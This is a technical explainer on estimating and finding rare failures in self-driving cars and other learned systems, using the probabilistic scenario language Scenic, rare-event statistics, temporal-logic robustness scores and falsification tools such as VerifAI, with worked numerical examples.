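# Testing and Debugging Machine-Learning Systems for Rare Failures with Probabilistic Programs

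## Why rare failures defeat ordinary testing

Testing for rare failures deals with machines that work almost all the time. It has become harder as machines have acquired learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Nobody can work out the conditions in which a neural network will fail by reading the millions of numbers inside it. One family of methods starts from a short program that describes the conditions of use and chooses among them at random. Testers run the machine in simulated situations generated by that program, then use the failures to estimate how often the machine fails, find out why, and retrain it. Most of the published work concerns cars and aircraft.

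In a self-driving car, a neural network detects obstacles in camera images, and a controller uses its reports to decide when to brake. Together they form a closed loop with the street, because braking changes the car's position and therefore the next image, and other drivers react to the car. If the network misses an obstacle in one image and finds it a tenth of a second later, the miss is usually harmless, but at high speed and short range it may cause a crash. A score on a set of photographs cannot distinguish these cases, so testers run the whole system. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to do so: flaws in complex systems often occur at the interfaces between components, where separate tests of each part miss them.

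A fleet can have a good average safety record and still have, for a long time, a bad fault that appears only in rare conditions. By Waymo's own figures, its robotaxis have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes on city streets than average human drivers would have over the same distance. Yet in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. The closed-lane fault caused no collisions or injuries. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* notes that Waymo had already issued a recall over freeway construction zones earlier that year, then resumed freeway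 service in the summer.

### Runs, scores and the failure probability

A simulator is software that computes what the car's sensors would receive and how the car and everything around it would move. A run is one simulation in one situation. Runs endanger nobody, can go faster than real time, and can happen on many computers at once.

O'Kelly and colleagues supply the notation that most later work shares. Let X stand for a situation: the weather, the positions of the other vehicles, the habits of their drivers. The operating distribution, P0, is the probability distribution of the situations that the system is expected to meet in use. Each run receives a safety score f(X), which is lower when the run came closer to disaster. Their score is the minimum time to collision, roughly the smallest number of seconds that ever separated the car from an impact if everyone had kept going as they were.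 A run fails when the score is at or below a threshold γ, and the failure probability is

p = P0( f(X) ≤ γ ).

When γ is zero, only actual collisions count as failures. Raising γ to half a second also counts near misses, which makes p larger. The definition doesn't refer to the internals of the car's software, so the method can treat the system as a black box.

The failure probability p depends on both the system and the operating distribution. For example, the same car running the same software has a different failure probability in a dry Phoenix summer than in a Boston winter.

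O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability that a car will fail instead of trying to prove that it never will. They argue that such a proof is too much to ask, since any car can crash through another driver's fault. "Correct" behaviour is also hard to define in advance. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck has broken a rule but may have done the right thing.

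### A program that makes random choices

Somebody has to write P0 down. The obvious shortcut, placing objects at random, works badly. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Scenic*, point out that a uniform choice among all arrangements of a dozen cars gives cars that face sideways or backward, and cars that overlap. A probabilistic program is a better tool. It is an ordinary program with two additions: it can make random choices, and it can impose conditions that the choices must satisfy. Three lines are enough to show both:

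```
fog = true with probability 0.1, otherwise false
gap = a distance from 0 to 50 metres, all equally likely
require gap > 25 or not fog
```

The first two lines choose the weather and the distance to the car ahead. The third encodes the belief that drivers in fog keep at least 25 metres apart. The simplest way to run the program is to make both choices, check the condition, and start again if it fails. Each run that passes the check yields one test situation, and the program defines a probability distribution over these situations.

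The condition also lowers the chance of fog. Before the check, 10% of executions have fog, and in half of those the gap is too short. The check therefore discards foggy executions amounting to 5% of the total. The remaining 95% includes the other 5% with fog, so the chance of fog is now 5/95, or about 5.3%. A tester who wants fog to stay at 10% has to write the program differently, for instance by choosing a gap between 25 and 50 metres whenever there is fog. For an event this common, the error is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the same error in a rare condition can halve or double an estimate of p.

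A scenario program is a probabilistic program, each run of which generates a test situation. Fremont and colleagues designed the language Scenic for writing these programs, and it can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic in about 20 lines.

### What plain random sampling costs

The direct way to estimate p is to draw N situations from the operating distribution, simulate each one, count the failures K, and report K/N. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo. It has no bias, and its typical error is easy to compute. A single run fails with probability p, so the standard error of K/N is the square root of p(1−p)/N. Dividing by p gives the relative error, e, the error as a fraction of the quantity that the tester wants to know:

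e = √( (1−p) / (Np) ) ≈ 1/√(Np), and therefore N ≈ 1/(p e²).

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes N = 100,000 × 100, or 10 million runs. Under the formula, the expected number of failures, Np, equals 1/e², so a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures whatever the value of p. When failures are rare, nearly all the computing goes into successful runs, which add almost nothing to the precision.

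Fewer runs give a much less precise estimate. A million runs would produce about 10 failures and a relative error of 32%. With 100,000 runs, the tester expects one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If each run takes ten seconds, 10 million runs take one machine a little over three years. A hundred machines would take twelve days, and the tester would have to repeat the runs after every change to the software.

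A test campaign with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure probability. A system that fails with probability p passes N independent runs with probability (1−p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A system with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run, so 3/N is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. After a million clean runs, that bound is 3 failures per million. If each run represents one trip, a fleet that makes a million trips a day could still average three failures a day and be consistent with the tests.

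The bound holds only if the tester drew the runs independently from the operating distribution and the system stayed the same throughout. If developers run a fixed list of a thousand tests a thousand times and every run passes, the bound does not apply to the million passes, because they have tried only a thousand situations. Developers also cannot count a clean record toward a new version of the software without an argument that the new version is no worse.

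### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known use of these formulas involves miles driven rather than simulations. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time of the study, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

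With no deaths, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles of driving (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. (The 96 comes from the rule of 1/e² failures, multiplied by 1.96² for the stricter confidence level.) Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. More common events require far fewer miles. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough.

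The benchmark death rate has hardly changed in ten years. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless fleets, however, have now covered far more distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the zero-failure calculation.

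Those miles include at least one death, however. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on the federal crash records, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Such a death counts in the statistics regardless of who was at fault. A single death raises the distance needed for the same 95% bound from about 272 million to about 430 million miles. Waymo states that it has not driven enough to reach statistical significance on fatalities.

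Ordinary crashes are frequent enough that counting them on the road is already informative. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars kept to slower streets.

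Even large mileage totals have two weaknesses. Waymo pools miles from successive versions of its software, because splitting them would leave too few for each version, so the total does not describe the current version alone. Waymo also says that it has only limited mileage on freeways, where the closed construction zones were, and its published comparison leaves those miles out.

### Three different questions

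Simulated trials are cheaper and safer than road trials, but a tester still needs 1/(p e²) of them. The tester can reduce that number only by choosing more carefully which situations to simulate, and the right choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one trip in 10,000 meets a closed lane, and that the car drives into one in ten of the closed lanes it meets. Closed lanes then contribute 1 in 100,000 to the failure probability. To measure that contribution to within 10%, a tester who draws whole trips from the operating distribution needs 10 million runs, as in the earlier example. If a scenario program includes a closed lane in every run, the tester measures the one-in-ten failure rate instead.

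Showing that a failure exists takes only one example, which about ten runs will produce on average. Falsification is the search for any violation, however improbable. It can be very fast because it isn't limited to likely situations, but for the same reason it might find a failure that the car would meet only once in a century. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety.

To estimate how often the failure happens, a tester can simulate about 1,000 runs with a closed lane in each, which will measure the one-in-ten failure rate to within 10%. The tester must then multiply that rate by the frequency of closed lanes, which can't be learned from simulating the car. If the true frequency is one trip in 1,000, the assumed frequency is off by a factor of ten, and so is the estimate, no matter how many runs went into it.

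To decide what to repair, an engineer needs to know what causes a failure, and neither a recording of one failure nor an accurate failure rate is enough to show that. To find the cause, the tester holds most of the situation fixed and varies the rest, such as the spacing of the cones, the angle of the sun, or the presence of a lorry that hides the signs. The tester then compares failing and successful runs to infer which features matter.

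The example is easy because somebody had already thought of closed lanes. Many failures occur only when several ordinary circumstances coincide, in combinations that nobody would list beforehand. The tester then has to find the dangerous region as well as sample from it.

The Scenic group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked mainly on finding and repairing failures. In a technical report in April 2018 and a conference paper in 2019, it named three uses for probabilistic programs in designing learned systems: training for rare events, testing under varied conditions, and debugging failures. Methods for estimating how often failures occur come from an older field, rare-event simulation, in which statisticians had worked out how to sample improbable events more often than they occur and then correct the estimate. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied these methods to a complete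 driving system with learned perception.

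## Writing operating conditions as a program

A tester looking for dangerous combinations that nobody has listed needs a description loose enough to include them but strict enough that every situation drawn from it makes sense. A Scenic program can describe anything from one fixed arrangement of objects to "a car on the road". Fremont and colleagues expect the most useful programs to lie between these extremes. One of their examples, in which a badly parked car pulls into the road as the tested car approaches, takes fewer than twenty lines.

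### Placing the parked car

The shortest driving program creates two cars:

```
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The name `ego` marks the car under test. Neither line gives a position, so both cars take the defaults that a library defines for the class `Car`: a uniformly random point on the road, facing the way traffic flows there. These two lines already define a probability distribution over pairs of places on the map. A few more lines put the second car at the kerb:

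```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

`Range(10, 20)` draws any number between 10 and 20 with equal probability, and `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks the direction of the turn. The spot is a random point on the stretch of kerb within the tested car's view, and its orientation is the direction of the road. The parked car stands half a metre to the left of the spot, turned 10 to 20 degrees from the road's direction. A name refers to a single draw, so if the program used `badAngle` for two parked cars, both would stand at the same angle.

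Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing ...` are specifiers. Each computes some of an object's properties from others. A car's position is its centre, so the position that leaves a half-metre gap at its side depends on its width, which depends on its model. The centre of a car 1.8 metres wide is 1.4 metres from the spot, while that of a bus 2.5 metres wide is 1.75 metres away. The heading depends on the position, because roads bend. Scenic therefore draws the model, looks up the width, computes the position and then sets the heading, whatever order the phrases are written in.

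In Scenic, an explicit specifier overrides a default, but two explicit specifiers for the same property cause an error, as do circular dependencies. Replacing `spot` with the bare coordinates `(10, 20)` would create a circular dependency. "Left" would then have to mean the car's own left, so the car's position would depend on its heading, which already depends on its position.

### Conditions that the author did not write

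Fremont and colleagues built three default requirements into Scenic: objects must not intersect, must lie inside the permitted region, and must be visible from the tested car. Scenic discards any scene that breaks one of them, so the two cars never overlap even though the program contains no rule against it.

These checks can change the example considerably. Suppose that the permitted region ends at the kerb and that the parked car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. When the car turns by an angle θ about its centre, the gap between its nearest corner and the kerb is

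1.4 − (0.9 cos θ + 2.25 sin θ) metres,

which reaches zero at 13.5 degrees. Scenic discards every steeper angle, and the range of 10 to 20 degrees shrinks to 10 to 13.5. A car of the same width but only 3.6 metres long fits up to 17.5 degrees. If the program draws the two lengths equally often, the check accepts about 35% of the long cars and 75% of the short ones, and short cars make up 68% of the scenes that remain. A gap of 0.75 metres would have kept every angle for both.

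The defaults also vary between versions of Scenic. According to the release notes, version 3 no longer requires objects to be visible. A program carried over from version 2 may therefore start producing hidden cars unless its author turns on a compatibility mode. These hidden cases may well be the important ones when the scenario is a car pulling out unexpectedly.

Version 3 also replaced flat rectangles with three-dimensional shapes. A car can pass under the branches of a tree modeled with its real shape, but a rectangular box around the tree would block it. Objects can now hide one another, and Scenic checks whether an object is visible by tracing rays from the viewer. The Scenic manual page *Visibility System* warns that the check can miss a visible object because the number of rays is finite.

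Authors add conditions of their own with `require`. The line

```
require (distance to parked) > 20
```

keeps the tested car more than 20 metres away at the start. Another command, `mutate parked`, adds random noise to a car's position and heading, by default with standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees. It suits a tester who has one recorded scene and wants variations on it. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements. With a gap of only half a metre, the noise would push many of the cars over the kerb, and the checks would remove them.

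### Making it pull out

So far the program describes a single moment. To make the parked car move, the author adds `with behavior PullOut` to its description and defines the behaviour:

```
behavior PullOut():
    threshold = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
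        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

At each time step, Scenic collects every agent's actions and passes them to the simulator, which advances the simulation and returns the new positions. The parked car waits until the tested car comes within the threshold, then starts to follow the lane.

Scenic draws the threshold once, when the behaviour starts. If the line that draws it were inside the loop, Scenic would draw a new threshold at every step, and the parked car would pull out as soon as one exceeded the distance to the tested car. With the tested car approaching at 10 metres per second and ten steps per second, the parked car would have pulled out by the time the tested car was 15 metres away in 85% of runs instead of 50%. The scenario would be noticeably easier for the tested car, although the program has the same range of thresholds.

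Scenic checks the `interrupt` block's condition at every step. If any object is within 5 metres, the car pauses lane following, brakes fully for one step, and then resumes where it left off. In this scenario the interrupt can leave the car stopped halfway out of its space, directly in front of the tested car. An author can stack several interrupts, with later ones taking priority over earlier ones, and so can add one bad habit to a library's model of an ordinary driver without changing the original code.

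### What the program defines

A run of the program yields a scene and a policy. The scene fixes every property of every object at the start. The policy maps the simulation's history to the next actions of the agents other than the tested car, and it may make random choices. Scenic leaves the physics to the simulator and the tested car to its own software, so the program, the simulator and the tested system together define the distribution over complete simulation runs.

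Let g(x) be the probability of scene x when the program runs without its requirements, and let a be the total probability, under g, of the scenes that meet them. With the requirements in place, the program assigns probability g(x)/a to each scene x that meets them and zero to every other scene.

Requirements can also apply during the simulation. `require always` discards a run if a condition ever fails, and `require eventually` discards it if the condition never comes true. Both need care when the condition involves the tested car. A tester might write `require eventually ego in intersection` to make sure each run reaches the intersection. If the car crashes first, or stops because it mistakes a shadow for a wall, the requirement discards the run and the results omit the failure. Two versions of the driving software would also be tested on different distributions of scenarios, since each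 would cause different runs to be discarded. It is safer to apply such conditions only to the starting scene and the other agents, and to use the safety score to evaluate the tested car.

The mix of accepted runs also depends on what Scenic does after discarding a run. According to the Scenic release notes, version 2 by default made up to 100 attempts from the same starting scene, while version 3 draws a new scene. Suppose two kinds of starting scene are equally common, and runs meet the requirement 90% of the time from the first kind and 10% of the time from the second. If each discarded run is followed by a new scene, nine in ten accepted runs come from the first kind. With up to 100 attempts per scene, nearly every scene eventually produces an accepted run, so the split is about even.

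### Drawing scenes from it

Scenic samples by rejection, as in the fog example, redrawing the scene until every requirement holds. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution g(x)/a, and each takes 1/a attempts on average. The number of attempts can grow quickly as requirements are added. If ten independent requirements each hold half the time, Scenic needs an average of 1,024 attempts per scene.

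To lower it, Fremont and colleagues remove positions that are certain to fail before any sampling begins. They call this pruning, and it leaves the final distribution unchanged. They describe four kinds:

- **Containment.** A car 1.8 metres wide cannot have its centre within 0.9 metres of the road's edge. On a road 7 metres wide, cutting off those strips removes about a quarter of the area.
- **Orientation.** If the program asks for an oncoming car within 50 metres, Scenic can drop every stretch of road that has no opposing traffic within that distance.
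- **Size.** Some stretches are too narrow to hold a whole arrangement, such as several lanes of dense traffic. A car can stand in one of them only if another stretch is near enough to hold the rest.
- **Reachability.** A car that must enter an intersection within 10 seconds, and cannot exceed 15 metres per second, has to start within 150 metres of it.

In their experiments, every reasonable scenario needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds, and pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more. They note that rejection never ends if no scene can satisfy the requirements. Scenic's sampling function therefore stops after 2,000 attempts by default. The sampler would almost never reach this limit at an acceptance rate of 1 in 300, but at 1 in 2,000 it would fail 37% of the time.

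Sampling a scene takes far less time than simulating it. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In its tests, drawing a scene with 1 to 16 other vehicles took 0.08 to 0.09 seconds, while simulating it took 103 to 155 seconds. A tester can therefore reject hundreds of scenes before simulation in less time than one simulation takes. If Scenic can check a requirement only during the simulation, each violation may waste two minutes.

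### A requirement that holds half the time

A requirement can carry a probability. Suppose that the program also places a lorry at random, and that the lorry hides the parked car in 20% of scenes. The tester wants more of these and writes:

```
require[0.5] not (ego can see parked)
```

The statement `require[p]` expresses a soft requirement, which Fremont and colleagues define as one that Scenic enforces with probability p and otherwise ignores. They state that the condition will then hold with probability at least p, but whether it does depends on when Scenic randomly chooses whether to enforce the requirement.

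If Scenic tosses the coin once per scene and keeps the result through all the attempts, the car must be hidden in half of the scenes. In the other half, it is hidden 20% of the time, as before, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%.

Now suppose that Scenic tosses the coin again at every attempt. The car is hidden in 20% of attempts, and these always pass. The car is visible in the other 80%, and half of these pass because the coin lifts the requirement, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all attempts. The car would therefore be hidden in 0.2/0.6, or 33%, of the attempts that pass. This is less than the specified 50% because each failed attempt leads to another toss that may lift the requirement.

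Scenic tosses the coin once per scene, so the answer is 60%. In the procedure given in its *Scene Generation* documentation, step 1 chooses which soft requirements to enforce, and after a rejection the procedure repeats from step 2. The usual description of a probabilistic program, in which every execution that breaks a requirement is discarded, would suggest 33%.

The condition therefore holds with probability at least p, as promised, but the tester who wrote 0.5 gets it 60% of the time. In general, it holds with probability p + (1 − p)r, where r is its probability without the requirement. Here r is 20%, so the tester would have to write 0.375 to get exactly half. The tester can easily estimate r by removing the requirement, generating a few thousand scenes without simulating them, and counting how many meet the condition.

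### Rates under a program and rates on the road

The soft requirement also changes the measured failure rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tested car hits the parked car in 1 run in 100 when the lorry hides it, and in 1 in 1,000 when it does not. If the lorry hides the car in 20% of real encounters, the failure rate is 0.28%. Under the program with `require[0.5]`, the same software fails more than twice as often, at 0.64%. Hard requirements, including the defaults, can shift the rate too. A failure rate measured under a program applies to the road only if the program's distribution matches the road's, or if the tester corrects for the difference.

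Ito and Azumi measured such a shift. They tested Autoware at an intersection with blind corners and counted an "edge case" whenever another vehicle came within set time margins of the tested car. When the other vehicle started anywhere on its approach road after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs were edge cases. When they restricted its starting position to a band near the intersection and released it as the tested car arrived, 20 of 25 were. The other vehicle's average speed also rose, from 7.5 to 11.5 metres per second. As intended, the constraints cut the time needed to find one edge case from 260 to 110 seconds, but neither 40% nor 80% is an estimate of how often Autoware has close calls.

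Rates under a program are more useful for comparisons. In a second experiment, a vehicle ran a red light at an intersection with poor visibility. Autoware crashed in 39 of 50 runs when it used only its own sensors, and in 20 of 50 when it also received the positions of other road users through a shared map. Both sets of runs used the same program and matched random seeds. This is good evidence that the shared positions help at that intersection, at least when they arrive without delay or error, as they did in the simulator.

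### Languages without probabilities

Most of the industry describes test scenarios in other languages, chiefly a standard called OpenSCENARIO. Ito and Azumi explain that its 1.x versions specialise in concrete scenarios, in which the user fixes every value, and that version 2.0 added constraints, so one description can cover many cases. M-SDL, a language from the testing company Foretellix that contributed to version 2.0, takes a similar approach. The user states constraints, and a solver picks values that satisfy them. Neither language requires the user to state how likely each value is.

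That is enough for finding failures but not for estimating how often they happen, because the share of failing tests depends on how the solver chooses among the permitted values. Two solvers could give very different shares for the same description and car.

Every random choice made within a Scenic program has a probability, though often only by default. For the images in their main study, Fremont and colleagues based car colours on real statistics, but they made positions uniform over the road, time of day uniform over 24 hours, and the 13 car models equally likely. These choices are reasonable for testing an image detector but do not describe real traffic. Scenic also lets an author have an outside search tool set a parameter, and the tool may shift the parameter's values toward failures as testing proceeds. A program with such parameters has no fixed distribution of its own.

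### Who writes the programs

Writing scenario programs takes time and some skill, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to write Scenic programs from 30 English descriptions. Without examples or documentation, GPT-4o produced no program that compiled. When it was given three similar examples, a guide to Scenic and a list of reasoning steps, 87% of its programs compiled and 70% produced a simulation.

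Eleven researchers with automotive experience then rated the output of five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest of the five, with 52.8 points out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5Coder with 14 billion parameters, which runs on a single good graphics card, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score. Together, the five models earned 337 of 500 possible points on easy scenarios but 120 of 500 on hard ones.

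The results for the Qwen2.5Coder family show how little it means that a program runs:

| Parameters (billions) | Programs that compiled | Programs that produced a simulation | Similarity to the reference text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 17% | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 83% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 87% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 80% | 70% | 0.66 |
| 14 | 83% | 77% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 73% | 63% | 0.66 |

The model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the most programs that ran, but they often left out key elements of the description or added others. With 30 descriptions per model, the gap between 90% and 73% is only five programs, so the order of the larger models means little. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones write much better code. Even with better models, the evaluation would be limited because raters saw each program's code and a video of one simulation, and one simulation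 cannot show whether the program draws its situations with sensible probabilities.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) summarised crash reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn each summary into a Scenic program. Generating each program took about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections by hand, usually to spatial relations or complicated behaviours. The team produced 27 near-accident scenarios this way.

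They also used a conventional program to generate 200 scenarios of ordinary driving from lists of manoeuvres and relative positions. They chose 100 of the 1,616 possible combinations without pedestrians and 100 of the 3,232 with one pedestrian, picking each new scenario to be as different as possible from those already chosen. The selection covers every listed manoeuvre but gives no extra weight to common ones, so the tests are varied but don't reflect how often each manoeuvre occurs in real traffic.

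The benchmark scores each run against up to 19 rules, which range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort. A car can't always obey all of them. For example, it may have to leave its lane to avoid hitting a scooter rider who falls in front of it. Chang and colleagues therefore rank the rules and give each a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule then adds more to the total than breaking all the lower ones together, because 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(m−1) equals 2^m − 1. They divide the total by its maximum to get an error value between 0 and 1. In 81% of comparisons, a version of the ranking matched human judgements of which of two drives was better. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

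They tested two simple driving programs in simulation, a rule-based one that follows a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each scenario had 30 runs, and a search tool directed the runs toward violations. In ordinary driving without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based program broke at least one rule in 77% of runs and the trained one in 97%. These figures are high partly because of the search and partly because any broken rule counts, however minor. In near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based program did worse, breaking a rule in 99% of runs against 96.5% for the trained one. Its average error value was also almost twice as high, at 0.47 against 0.25. Which driving program performs better therefore depends on the scenario programs the tester chooses.

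## Specifying failure and searching for it

Chang and colleagues' results depended on their 19 rules as much as on their scenarios. Besides a program that generates situations, a tester needs a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough for a computer to check on every run. A tester searching for failures also wants a safety score, because most runs succeed and a plain "pass" doesn't help in choosing what to try next.

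### From a rule to a number

Testers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used version, signal temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when the comparison must hold. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

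Take the rule "always stay more than 5 metres from the crossing car". The margin at each time step is the distance minus 5. An invented run of five steps might look like this:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Margin (metres) | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 2.0 |

The robustness of a run is the margin by which the whole run satisfies the specification. "Always" covers every step, so the robustness here is the smallest of the five margins, −0.8 metres. It is negative because the run broke the rule, in this case by 0.8 metres. If the rule had required more than 5 metres only "eventually", one step above 5 metres would have been enough, and the robustness would be the largest margin, 9.0 metres. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign, so a computer can score a long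 formula piece by piece. Robustness can serve as the safety score f, with a failure threshold of zero.

Rules that combine different quantities can give misleading scores. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Enough separation in either direction prevents it, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of the two margins. Aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 20 vertically score 100, while aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 190 vertically score 90. These scores rank the second pair as slightly closer to failure, even though the first pair only has to lose a sixth of its horizontal gap to fail and the second has to lose almost half of its vertical gap. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives 0.2 and 0.9, which more sensibly ranks the first pair as closer to failure.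 Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate robustness.

### What each score favours

A distance rule doesn't account for speed. Two cars travelling 4 metres apart at the same speed break the 5-metre rule, yet their time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. A car approaching a stationary one at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away satisfies the rule by 25 metres, but it is 1.5 seconds from impact. A search that minimises distance will therefore find a lot of slow, dense traffic, while one that minimises time to collision will find fast approaches.

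The right threshold for failure also depends on how the gap between vehicles is measured. O'Kelly and colleagues divided the gap between two vehicles by the rate at which it was shrinking. They measured the gap from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, and their simulation stops at contact, so even a crash scores above zero. A threshold of zero would count no crashes, so they used thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds.

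Suppose the tested car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. At contact, the other vehicle's edge is 2.25 metres from the tested car's centre in a frontal crash but only 0.9 metres in a sideswipe. To score 0.14 seconds or less, the frontal crash needs a closing speed of at least 16 metres per second, while the sideswipe needs only 6.4. O'Kelly and colleagues found frequent sideswipes among their most dangerous runs and attribute them to this choice of score. Their example videos also include a crash and a run without a crash that both scored 0.23 seconds. They therefore estimate the probability of a low score, which overlaps with crashing but is not the same event.

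Chang and colleagues show that it also matters how a score combines the breaches in a run. For rules about keeping clear of other vehicles, they use the worst single breach by default and offer the sum of all breaches as an alternative. A car that comes 2 metres too close for one step scores worse than a car that stays half a metre too close for ten steps if the score is the worst breach (2 against 0.5), but better if it is the sum (2 against 5).

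For the rule about staying on the drivable area, the natural score is the area of the car that lies outside. That score stops changing once the whole car has left the road, however far the car goes, so they also added a term for distance.

### The search loop

With a numerical score, falsification becomes a search for the lowest score. The tester can use general-purpose optimisation methods that need only the score of each run. The search requires a range of permitted situations but no operating distribution.

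Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit from the Scenic group that organises the work as a loop:

1. A sampler chooses the features of a situation, such as the positions and colours of the cars, from given ranges or from a Scenic program.
2. A simulator runs the tested system in that situation.
3. A monitor computes the robustness of the run.
4. VerifAI records the features and the score in a table.
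5. The sampler chooses the next situation, with or without regard to the scores so far.

The loop searches over features with a plain meaning rather than over camera pixels. A search over pixels could produce images that a camera would never capture on a real street.

Passive samplers choose situations without using the scores from earlier runs. The simplest draws at random. Another follows the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the range. For one feature scaled from 0 to 1, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Active samplers use the scores to decide where to search next. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then tries a situation where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution toward the lowest-scoring runs.

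In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when that estimate fell below 15 metres. Dreossi and colleagues searched over the objects' positions and orientations, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. They found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Few testers would have thought to list that combination beforehand. *VerifAI* has also been used in industry. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applies it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground.

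Active samplers find failures quickly but tend to find the same one repeatedly. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for finding varied failures and active samplers for finding many similar ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise says that falsification in general tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

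When a search finds no failures, testers need to know how much of the space it covered. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage, including the size of the largest region that contains no sample. These measures work well when there are only a few features. With ten values per feature, two features have 100 combinations and six have a million. If a pedestrian can change both components of his acceleration at each of 50 time steps, there are 100 features, and no feasible number of runs will cover their combinations.

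### Searching one step at a time

Adaptive stress testing deals with such long runs by treating the search as a sequence of decisions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set a learning algorithm against the tested system. At each time step the algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a pilot's next turn or climb, and the tested system responds. The algorithm tries to maximise its total reward, which has three parts:

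- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for instance the closest approach of two aircraft.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the algorithm favors likely runs. With a large enough bonus, it searches first for a failure and then for a likelier one. Suppose one failure takes ten disturbances with probability 0.5 each, and another takes nine with probability 0.9 each and one with probability 0.001. The products are about 0.00098 and 0.00039, so the algorithm ranks the first failure higher, even though nine of the ten disturbances in the second are more probable than any in the first.

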